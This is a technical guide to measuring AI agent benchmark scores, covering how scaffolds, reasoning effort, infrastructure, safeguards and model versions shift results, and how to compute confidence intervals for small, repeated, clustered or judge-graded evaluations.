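The stopping rule and the budget determine when a trial ends. A tight token limit may mostly cut off runs that were going to fail anyway. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run. Time limits can penalize a slow scaffold instead of a slow model. Anthropic switched its Terminal-Bench scaffold from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent because, at one effort setting, Terminus-2 had 2.7 times as many timeouts. The cause was how it waited for commands to finish.

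### How much the scaffold matters

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that scores 65%, a relative change of 11% would be only about seven points. Zhang and colleagues read both figures as points, which is the more natural reading of a gap between two percentages. But Epoch AI writes "percentage point" for another result in the same newsletter, so these figures could still be relative changes.

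Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested three models, each with three scaffolds, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and averaged two runs:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal scaffold had no compaction, retries or checks. The full one had all three and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

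The experiment's design favored that result. The researchers chose models that were already close together on a leaderboard, and the minimal scaffold lacked features that most coding products have. When they compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. But six is the most reversals that three scaffolds can produce, and three random orderings would produce six about 47% of the time, so the three models may have been about equally good.

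*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a much smaller effect with three existing scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. If half the attempts succeeded, the scaffold would typically shift the success rate by about 2.7 points from the average, and the model by about eight points. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with the Pi scaffold than with the other two.

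Token use varied more between scaffolds than scores did. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but the share of tasks solved differed by only zero to eight percentage points. Only the largest of those score gaps was clearly more than chance. *BankerToolBench* (2026) also found that, on investment-banking tasks, the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

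But a poor match between model and scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across scaffolds. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that scaffolds mattered most for weaker models, so a model's strength is a poor predictor of how much the scaffold will affect its score.

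Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold option lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 tau-bench tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%. However, when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. Larger tests have less noise, but Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could still vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator should therefore rerun the old scaffold before crediting a gain to a new one.

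### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which the organization calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

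| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

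The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different harnesses and different effort settings, one maximum and the other high. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

The effect of effort also depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it does worse at low effort than with no reasoning. With the Adapter, all six scores are within 3.2 points of one another. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, perhaps because better planning prevented long, fruitless attempts. Among the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

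The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other models on the same minimal interface. It partly measures how well the model takes notes, since anything it leaves out of them is gone by the next request. ARC Prize considers good note-taking a fair thing to expect of a future general intelligence. The Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it, which is closer to what a customer using those features would see.

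OpenAI's launch page lists only the 99.9% score, in the same row as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to better match real use. ARC Prize says it will report results from both harnesses from now on, so the Claude score very probably came from the Standard one. If so, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 30.2%. Astra would still lead by 32.5 points, but that is less than half the 69.7-point gap on the launch page.

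ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own map readers and route planners for the games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats Astra's PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A common scaffold or the best one for each model

If every model uses the same scaffold, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. The Center for AI Safety does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, running every model with Terminus-2 and only a command line. A common scaffold also saves engineering work and makes the test easier for others to repeat.

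The objection is that no scaffold suits all models equally. An evaluator who used Codex for every model in *PolyWorkBench* would have underestimated Claude Opus 4.8 by more than 20 points. A very simple scaffold avoids favoring one developer's product, but it can still penalize models that rely on features it lacks, as the Standard harness may do with Astra.

Using the best scaffold for each model gives a better estimate of what the models can do. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can use any scaffold. But the score then also reflects the work of the people who built and tuned the scaffold. If a developer spends a month on its own model's scaffold and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap between the models' scores partly reflects that difference in effort.

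The choice of scaffold doesn't always change the ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks with a shared scaffold, with each developer's own scaffold and with the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups. No model's best score from three runs changed by more than 3.5 points, but Kimi's average over three runs rose by up to 5.5 points when it used a scaffold other than Claude Code.

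An evaluator can use a small grid of models and scaffolds to test whether the ranking holds across scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds. Suppose model A scores 60% in scaffold X and 70% in scaffold Y, while model B scores 64% and 66%. B leads by four points in X, and A leads by four in Y, so the ranking depends on the scaffold. A gains ten points from X to Y and B gains only two, which shows that A benefits much more from whatever Y adds.

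The evaluator should report both kinds of score when readers will use the result both to compare models and to judge what one model can do. In the example suite, the company should run Terminal-Bench in its own coding assistant to decide whether to switch models, and in a common scaffold if it wants to claim a lead over a competitor. It should also report both scores when a new scaffold might change the result by more than the lead. If it can run the benchmark only once, it should choose the scaffold that suits the decision it has to make.

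### Tuning on separate items

Finding a good scaffold or prompt requires trial and error, and doing this on the reported items can inflate the score through chance alone. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each gives the model a 60% chance on each of 100 items. Each prompt's score then has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average. On new items, the same prompt would average 60%. Real items vary in difficulty, which reduces the inflation somewhat. But tuning can also produce real gains that apply only to the tuning items, for example by adding a hint about a mistake that happens to be common among them.

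The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends separate exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets to prevent this inflation. The evaluator reads the model's answers to the exploratory items to catch misunderstandings and formatting problems, then compares prompts, tools and settings on the tuning set. Nobody should look at the evaluation set until those choices are final, because someone who has read its items may unintentionally tailor the prompt to them.

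Under the Network's starting percentages, an evaluator with 500 tasks might use 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the result. At a score of 60%, the standard error on 125 tasks is 4.4 points. But the Network notes that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share. If 100 tasks are enough to choose a prompt, the evaluator can keep 395 for the result and reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

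The evaluator should record every configuration it tried, including the ones it rejected, and put similar effort into tuning each model in a comparison. It should also check scaffolds written by other people. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites research that found that some worked examples in tau-bench's official few-shot scaffold overlap with the benchmark's test items, apparently in the airline tasks. A model using that scaffold might see part of the test in advance.

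Publishing only the highest score across effort levels, as OpenAI does, is a mild form of the same problem. Astra's six Adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3 average 98.3%, and the best is 1.6 points higher. Choosing the effort level in advance, or publishing the scores for all levels as ARC Prize did, avoids this.

### Effort, token limits and serving

Reasoning effort can affect scores much more on one benchmark than on another. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at higher settings, while Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled from low to maximum effort. Setting names aren't comparable between developers, so one company's "high" may involve far more reasoning than another's. Tokens, cost and time per task are better measures of how much work went into a score.

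A model can fail a task because its output exceeds a token limit. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The benchmark's maintainers hadn't turned on an option that raises this limit to 128,000 tokens, which they say might have helped. Evaluators should count these failures separately, because a model that reached the limit may have been close to a solution.

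The interface through which the harness reaches the model can affect scores as much as the scaffold. Developers often offer their own interface as well as a standard one that works with many companies' models. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between the two on tau-bench. OpenAI reported that its newer interface improved its models' results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

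An open model's score can also depend on which company serves it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found differences for every model. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, cut answers short or allowed fewer output tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI deliberately counted these errors as wrong answers, so the results show how much they can lower a score if an evaluator misses them. In one case, the effort setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

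The model developer's own service is the natural reference for checking other providers, but evaluators may not want to send it private test items. They can first compare the model's results on a few public items across services. A provider may also serve a compressed (quantized) copy of the model, which can perform worse, so evaluators should ask whether the copy is quantized and record the answer.

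### Machine resources

In an agentic test, the computer is part of the task, so it can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company measured this effect after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of the infrastructure. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

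Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six sets of resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap, keeping the scaffold and the tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% with strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The score was six points higher with no cap than with strict limits, a difference larger than the gap between many leading models.

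Up to three times the recommendation, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four, so avoided crashes can't explain most of the gain. The model was now succeeding with approaches that needed more memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science software, which uses up all the memory under strict limits. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less, so the memory limit partly determines which model looks better.

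The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic's other models showed an effect in the same direction, but it hasn't tested competitors' models rigorously. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container stops, and choosing both so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met this test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses the same method and gives every task eight hours, so leading models rarely run out of time. Anthropic also advises skepticism about leads of less than three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

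Scores can differ even when the settings match. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, measured 81% for GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic ran the same configuration and got 83%. Switching to Codex gave 83.4%, so changing who ran the test made a bigger difference than changing the scaffold.

### The checkpoint and its safeguards

A product name can cover more than one system. Anthropic (2026) released the same model weights as Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for everyone. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can take over.

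Anthropic's system card reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Both models ran each of the 89 tasks five times at high effort. In 20.9% of Fable 5's 445 trials, a classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself.

If Fable performed like Opus 4.8 in the 20.9% of trials that triggered the classifiers and like Mythos in the other 79.1%, it would score about 86.9%. Its actual score is 2.6 points lower. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder than average, or Opus may have struggled to continue another model's work. The gap could also be due to chance.

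Both scores are valid. The Mythos score measures what the underlying model can do, which is what a risk assessment needs. The Fable score is closer to what the public gets, but that depends on how a customer reaches the model. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically, while its API blocks the request by default, and the customer has to turn on the fallback or build one. If every blocked request ended the task, Fable could score at most 79.1% on the same trials. An evaluator should therefore record which safeguards were on, how often refusals occurred, and what happened after them.

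The checkpoint needs its own identifier because developers often test a model before it is finished. On ProgramBench, where models must rebuild programs from their compiled versions, Anthropic's published scores for Opus 4.8 come from a near-final snapshot. OpenAI warns that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its API differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat mode. The record should give the full version name or an internal checkpoint number, along with the test date. If the developer changes the model after the tests, the evaluator should rerun at least a sample of them before using the old scores for the released version.

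### Identifying a scaffold version

A scaffold's name and release number are rarely enough to identify it. In the tau-bench experiment that moved GPT-4o by 26.7 points, the researchers changed one option and no code. A complete record has these fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | Name, release number and commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the software |
| Configuration | Every option, including those left at their default values |
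| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt, task template and any worked examples |
| Tools | Each tool's version, description and output format, and any internet access |
| Memory and context | What carries over between requests, what triggers compaction and how it works |
| Errors and retries | Which errors allow another attempt, and how many |
| Stopping and budget | What ends a trial, and the limits on steps, tokens, time and money |
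| Checks and permissions | Any self-checking, and any actions that are blocked or need approval |
| Software environment | Exact container image and the versions of the packages inside it |

Most of these fields also appear in the Harness Card that Zhang and colleagues propose. Even the last field can affect scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave the model a different copy of the Node software from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the model rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed.

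The evaluator can store these fields in one file and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Two runs with the same hash used the same scaffold, as long as the file is complete. The hash can't show how two scaffolds differ, so readers need the fields as well. A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret can publish a hash of them instead, which shows whether the prompts changed between two models.

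Version numbers can then show which old scores are still comparable. Terminal-Bench now changes the first number when evaluators need to rerun the models, the second when they only need to regrade saved results, and the third when they can reuse the old scores. A scaffold could follow the same rule, with its first number changing whenever there is a change to what the model sees or can do. In Epoch AI's log for *SWE-bench Verified*, version 2.0.0 brought a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits, and scores rose so much that Epoch AI removed older results from its default graph. Version 2.0.1 followed a day later with an updated software component, and Epoch AI expected no change in the scores.

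## The confidence interval of a single score

A model that scores 94% on GPQA Diamond might score 93% or 95% if the evaluator repeated the test, and the score could move further on a different set of 198 questions. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a score. If evaluators computed 95% intervals correctly for a thousand scores, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value. Before calculating an interval, the evaluator has to decide which true value to estimate.

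### The same items or similar ones

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

Suppose a model gets the same 186 GPQA Diamond questions right and the same 12 wrong on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 93.9%, and more runs won't change that. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 198 questions might include six or twenty it can't answer.

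Keller and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the interval, using the scores of 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the study, the usual method gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy (accuracy on all questions of that kind) but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

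Many published intervals account for uncertainty only on the benchmark's own items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard calculates its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. OpenAI has used a similar method in its system cards and warned that it can make intervals too narrow. SWE-bench and tau-bench report scores with no interval. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

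Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression check, where the old and new models answer the same items. But a developer who tells customers that its model is good at graduate-level science is making a claim about generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions outside the benchmark. Most launch claims are of this kind, so the wider interval for generalized accuracy is the better default.

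That interval assumes that the items are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, as Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Real benchmarks aren't sampled this way. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that passed a filter, so "similar questions" has to mean questions that would pass the same filter. Thomas Bloom hand-picked the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, so a model's results on them are weak evidence about other open problems, and the number solved is more informative than an interval.

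### One trial per item

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. It scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average:

variance of one item's score = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers on n items has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of correct answers by n turns it into a score and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

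standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so the measured score takes its place. By the central limit theorem, chance errors in an average follow a bell-shaped normal curve more and more closely as the number of items grows. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so

95% interval = score ± 1.96 × standard error

For a score of 94% on 198 items, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 94% ± 3.3 points, or 90.7% to 97.3%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

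The p(1 − p) formula only works when every item scores 0 or 1. With partial credit, the evaluator has to use the actual variance of the item scores. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark earn 0.4 and the other half earn 0.6. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the item scores is 0.1, but the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes the interval five times too wide. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for all its scores, including fractional ones.

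### Small benchmarks

For a model that gets 27 of 30 items right, the simple formula gives 90% ± 10.7 points, or 79.3% to 100.7%, which extends above the maximum possible score. For a model that gets all 30 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 30 correct answers don't prove that the model never makes a mistake.

The formula can understate the noise because it uses the measured score to estimate both the accuracy and the noise. At a score of 90%, it gives a standard error of 5.5 points. But if the true accuracy were 75%, the standard error would be 7.9 points, so a lucky score of 90% would be more likely than the formula implies.

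The Wilson interval avoids this by checking each possible accuracy against its own standard error. It contains every value of p for which the measured score s is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving this for p gives

Wilson interval = (s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 27 correct answers out of 30, this becomes

(0.900 + 0.064 ± 0.125) / 1.128 = 0.855 ± 0.111

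For a score of 27 out of 30, or 90%, the 95% Wilson interval is about 74% to 97%. It extends 16 points below the score and less than seven above it, because a score near 100% can overestimate the true accuracy by more than it can underestimate it. For 30 out of 30, the interval is 89% to 100%, close to the 90% lower limit given by the 3/n bound for a run without failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem, on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true accuracy they knew, then counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests gave worse results. Bootstrapping, which estimates the noise by resampling the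 items thousands of times, was also unreliable on small tests.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals both performed well. To compute a Bayesian interval, you start with an assumption about the model's accuracy, such as that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and update it with the results. For 27 correct answers out of 30, that assumption gives an interval of 74% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary.

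Many of the hardest benchmarks are small enough for the choice of interval to matter. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the simple interval would be 92.8% to 102.3%, while the Wilson interval is 87.4% to 99.6%. The difference is minor on a larger benchmark. For 94% on 198 items, the Wilson interval is 89.8% to 96.5%, about a point lower at each end than the simple one. The Wilson interval takes no extra work, so evaluators might as well use it for every pass-or-fail score with one trial per item. But Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, which describes a software library for these calculations, that the Wilson interval assumes item scores are independent and either 0 or 1, so repeated trials, partial credit and related items need other methods.

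### What repeated trials can and can't reduce

A model's score varies for two reasons. Some items are harder for it than others, so the score depends on which items are in the benchmark. The model can also succeed on an item in one trial and fail in the next. Miller separates these sources of variance. With K trials on each of n items,

standard error = √((between + within / K) / n)

Here, "between" is the variance of the model's success rates across items, and "within" is the average variance of repeated trials on the same item. For pass-or-fail scores, the two add up to p(1 − p).

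Suppose a model's average score is 80% on 100 items, with a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. The standard errors for the two kinds of accuracy, in percentage points, are:

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| No limit | 3.2 | 0 |

Running every item five times reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy from 4.0 points to 3.3. No number of trials can get it below 3.2, because repeating the same 100 items provides no information about other items. For benchmark accuracy, only the within-item variance counts, so the standard error keeps falling toward zero as trials are added. Running 500 suitable items once each would take the same number of trials and give a standard error of 1.8 points for generalized accuracy. New items are therefore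 better than repeated trials when available.

Repeating each question reduces the standard error more on some benchmarks than on others. Keller and colleagues found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small data tables and one on judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but those questions differed more in difficulty. Repetition would therefore reduce the standard error more on the logic task.

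To calculate the standard error from repeated trials, the evaluator averages the trials for each item, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by √n. Counting every trial as a separate item would understate the standard error in the example with five trials, giving 1.8 points instead of 3.3. Anthropic's 91.31% for Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond comes from five attempts at each of 198 questions. Treating the 990 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points. The correct figure could be as high as 2.0, depending on how often the model missed the same questions in all five trials.

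Estimating the two variances separately takes at least two trials per item. If a model succeeds in a share q of its K trials on an item, the estimated within-item variance for that item is q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1). For four successes in five trials, this is 0.16 × 5/4 = 0.20. The evaluator averages these estimates over all the items, then subtracts that average divided by K from the variance of the items' mean scores to get the between-item variance. With both variances from a small pilot run, the evaluator can work out how many trials per item are worth running. Miller's rule is to stop adding trials once the within-item variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-item variance.

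Miller advises against reducing the noise by turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions directly, without reasoning first. If it would get a question right 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will always get it right at zero. If it would get it right 40% of the time, it will always get it wrong. The randomness within questions disappears, but the differences between questions grow by the same amount if the average score stays the same. The average can also change. In one of Miller's examples, it rises from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature customers will use.

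### Items that share a source

All the formulas so far assume that the results on different items are independent, which is often false. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Similarly, a coding benchmark may take dozens of tasks from one repository.

The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such benchmarks, allows for this. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's score and adds up the differences within each cluster, here a passage. If these sums are D₁, D₂ and so on, then

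clustered standard error = √(D₁² + D₂² + …) / n

Suppose a test has 10 questions on each of 10 passages, and a model gets every question right on eight passages and every question wrong on the other two. Its score is 80%, and the ordinary standard error is 4.0 points. To calculate the clustered standard error, we first add up the deviations from the mean score within each passage. The sum is 10 × 0.2 = 2 for each of the eight passages the model got right and 10 × (−0.8) = −8 for each of the other two. The squares of these sums add up to 160, so the clustered standard error is √160 / 100, or 12.6 points. A test with only 10 independent questions would have the same standard error at this score, because the other nine questions about each passage added no information.

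Real benchmarks fall between this case and full independence. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The evaluator therefore has to calculate the adjustment separately for each benchmark.

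Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether evaluators can predict the effect of clustering before they run a benchmark. The standard formula says that if m items come from each source, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between sources. On GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its templates for grade-school problems into many variants, ρ was about 0.74 for a small open mathematics model. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when 10 templates supplied 10 problems each. The formula predicts a ratio of 2.8, but the actual ratio was 3.5. This is because the 100-template tests used up much of a small pool of templates, so their scores were unusually similar. After Qiu corrected for the size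 of the pool, the predictions were accurate to within a few percent.

Clustering matters much less on SWE-bench Verified. Across 129 systems, differences between repositories typically accounted for 3.4% of the variance. The standard deviation of a 40-task score was 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random and 9.0 points when they came from two repositories.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole sources. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with only one, because the variation between sources can't be estimated from a single source. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the factor in the formula worked better in these cases. Coverage was then at least 93% for ordinary scores, but as low as 76% for pass@16.

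Safety tests often have hidden clusters, because evaluators ask the same question in several ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions in six wordings each and treats them as 30 independent items, not 180.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical model that can estimate an AI model's ability, the difficulty of each item and several kinds of noise together. It uses the results of many AI models on the same items. In its simplest form,

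ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the AI model's probability of success on the item. If its ability is 2, it has an 88% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 73% chance on one of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3.

The mixed model is named for its mix of fixed and random effects. The abilities are fixed effects, because the evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models. The item difficulties are random effects, meaning the mixed model treats them as a sample from a larger population, usually one with a normal distribution. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over that distribution. If the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, an AI model with an ability of 2 has a generalized accuracy of about 78%, even though it would solve an item of average difficulty 88% of the time.

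An evaluator can add a random effect for each shared source. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked several AI models the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its mixed model includes a random effect for each paper, which allows answers about the same paper to be correlated.

In Keller and colleagues' study, mixed models gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also estimated question difficulty. GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the AI models would miss. A question that looks far harder than the others may have a wrong answer key.

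The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. One is that item difficulties roughly follow a normal curve. A saturated benchmark may instead have many easy items and a few broken ones that are impossible to pass. The simple equation also assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every AI model. Contamination can violate this assumption, because a leaked item is easy only for the models that saw it. The equation further assumes that results are independent once the mixed model has accounted for ability and difficulty. According to NIST, evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and a failed check can reveal problems with the benchmark.

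A mixed model is worth the effort when an evaluator has item-level results from many AI models. For one AI model with a few trials per item, the simpler formulas require fewer assumptions and are easier for readers to check.

### Uncertainty from the judge

When a judge model grades the answers, the interval should allow for the judge's mistakes. If the judge rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the evaluator can rearrange the earlier formula for the measured score to estimate the true one:

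true score = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose the measured score is 82.8%, the judge never accepts a wrong answer, and experts find that it rejected 8 of 100 correct ones. The corrected score is 0.828 / 0.92, or 90%. But the 8% rejection rate is an estimate, with a Wilson interval of about 4% to 15%. At those limits, the corrected score would be 86% or 97%. Adding more benchmark items can't narrow this range, so experts would need to check more of the judge's decisions.

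Often there is no answer key, so judges score the answers, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose different judges' average scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 items and a sampling error of 4.0 points, this hardly matters, because the combined standard error is √(4.0² + 2²), or 4.5 points. With 2,000 items, the sampling error falls to 0.9 points, but the combined standard error is still 2.2. Ignoring the choice of judge would then make the standard error almost 60% too small. Averaging the verdicts of three judges would reduce the combined standard error to about 1.5 points.

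Messing saw this effect in a simulation based on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He replaced the voters with judge models. With 100 matches, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around one judge's ratings.

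In the current version of his paper, Messing reports that naive standard errors are 53–70% smaller than corrected ones, which account for choices such as the judge and the prompt. The corrected interval is therefore 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide as the naive one. Kaplan cites the same work for a figure of 40–60%, which may come from an earlier version. The gap depends on the benchmark, the scoring method and the number of items, so neither range is a general correction factor.

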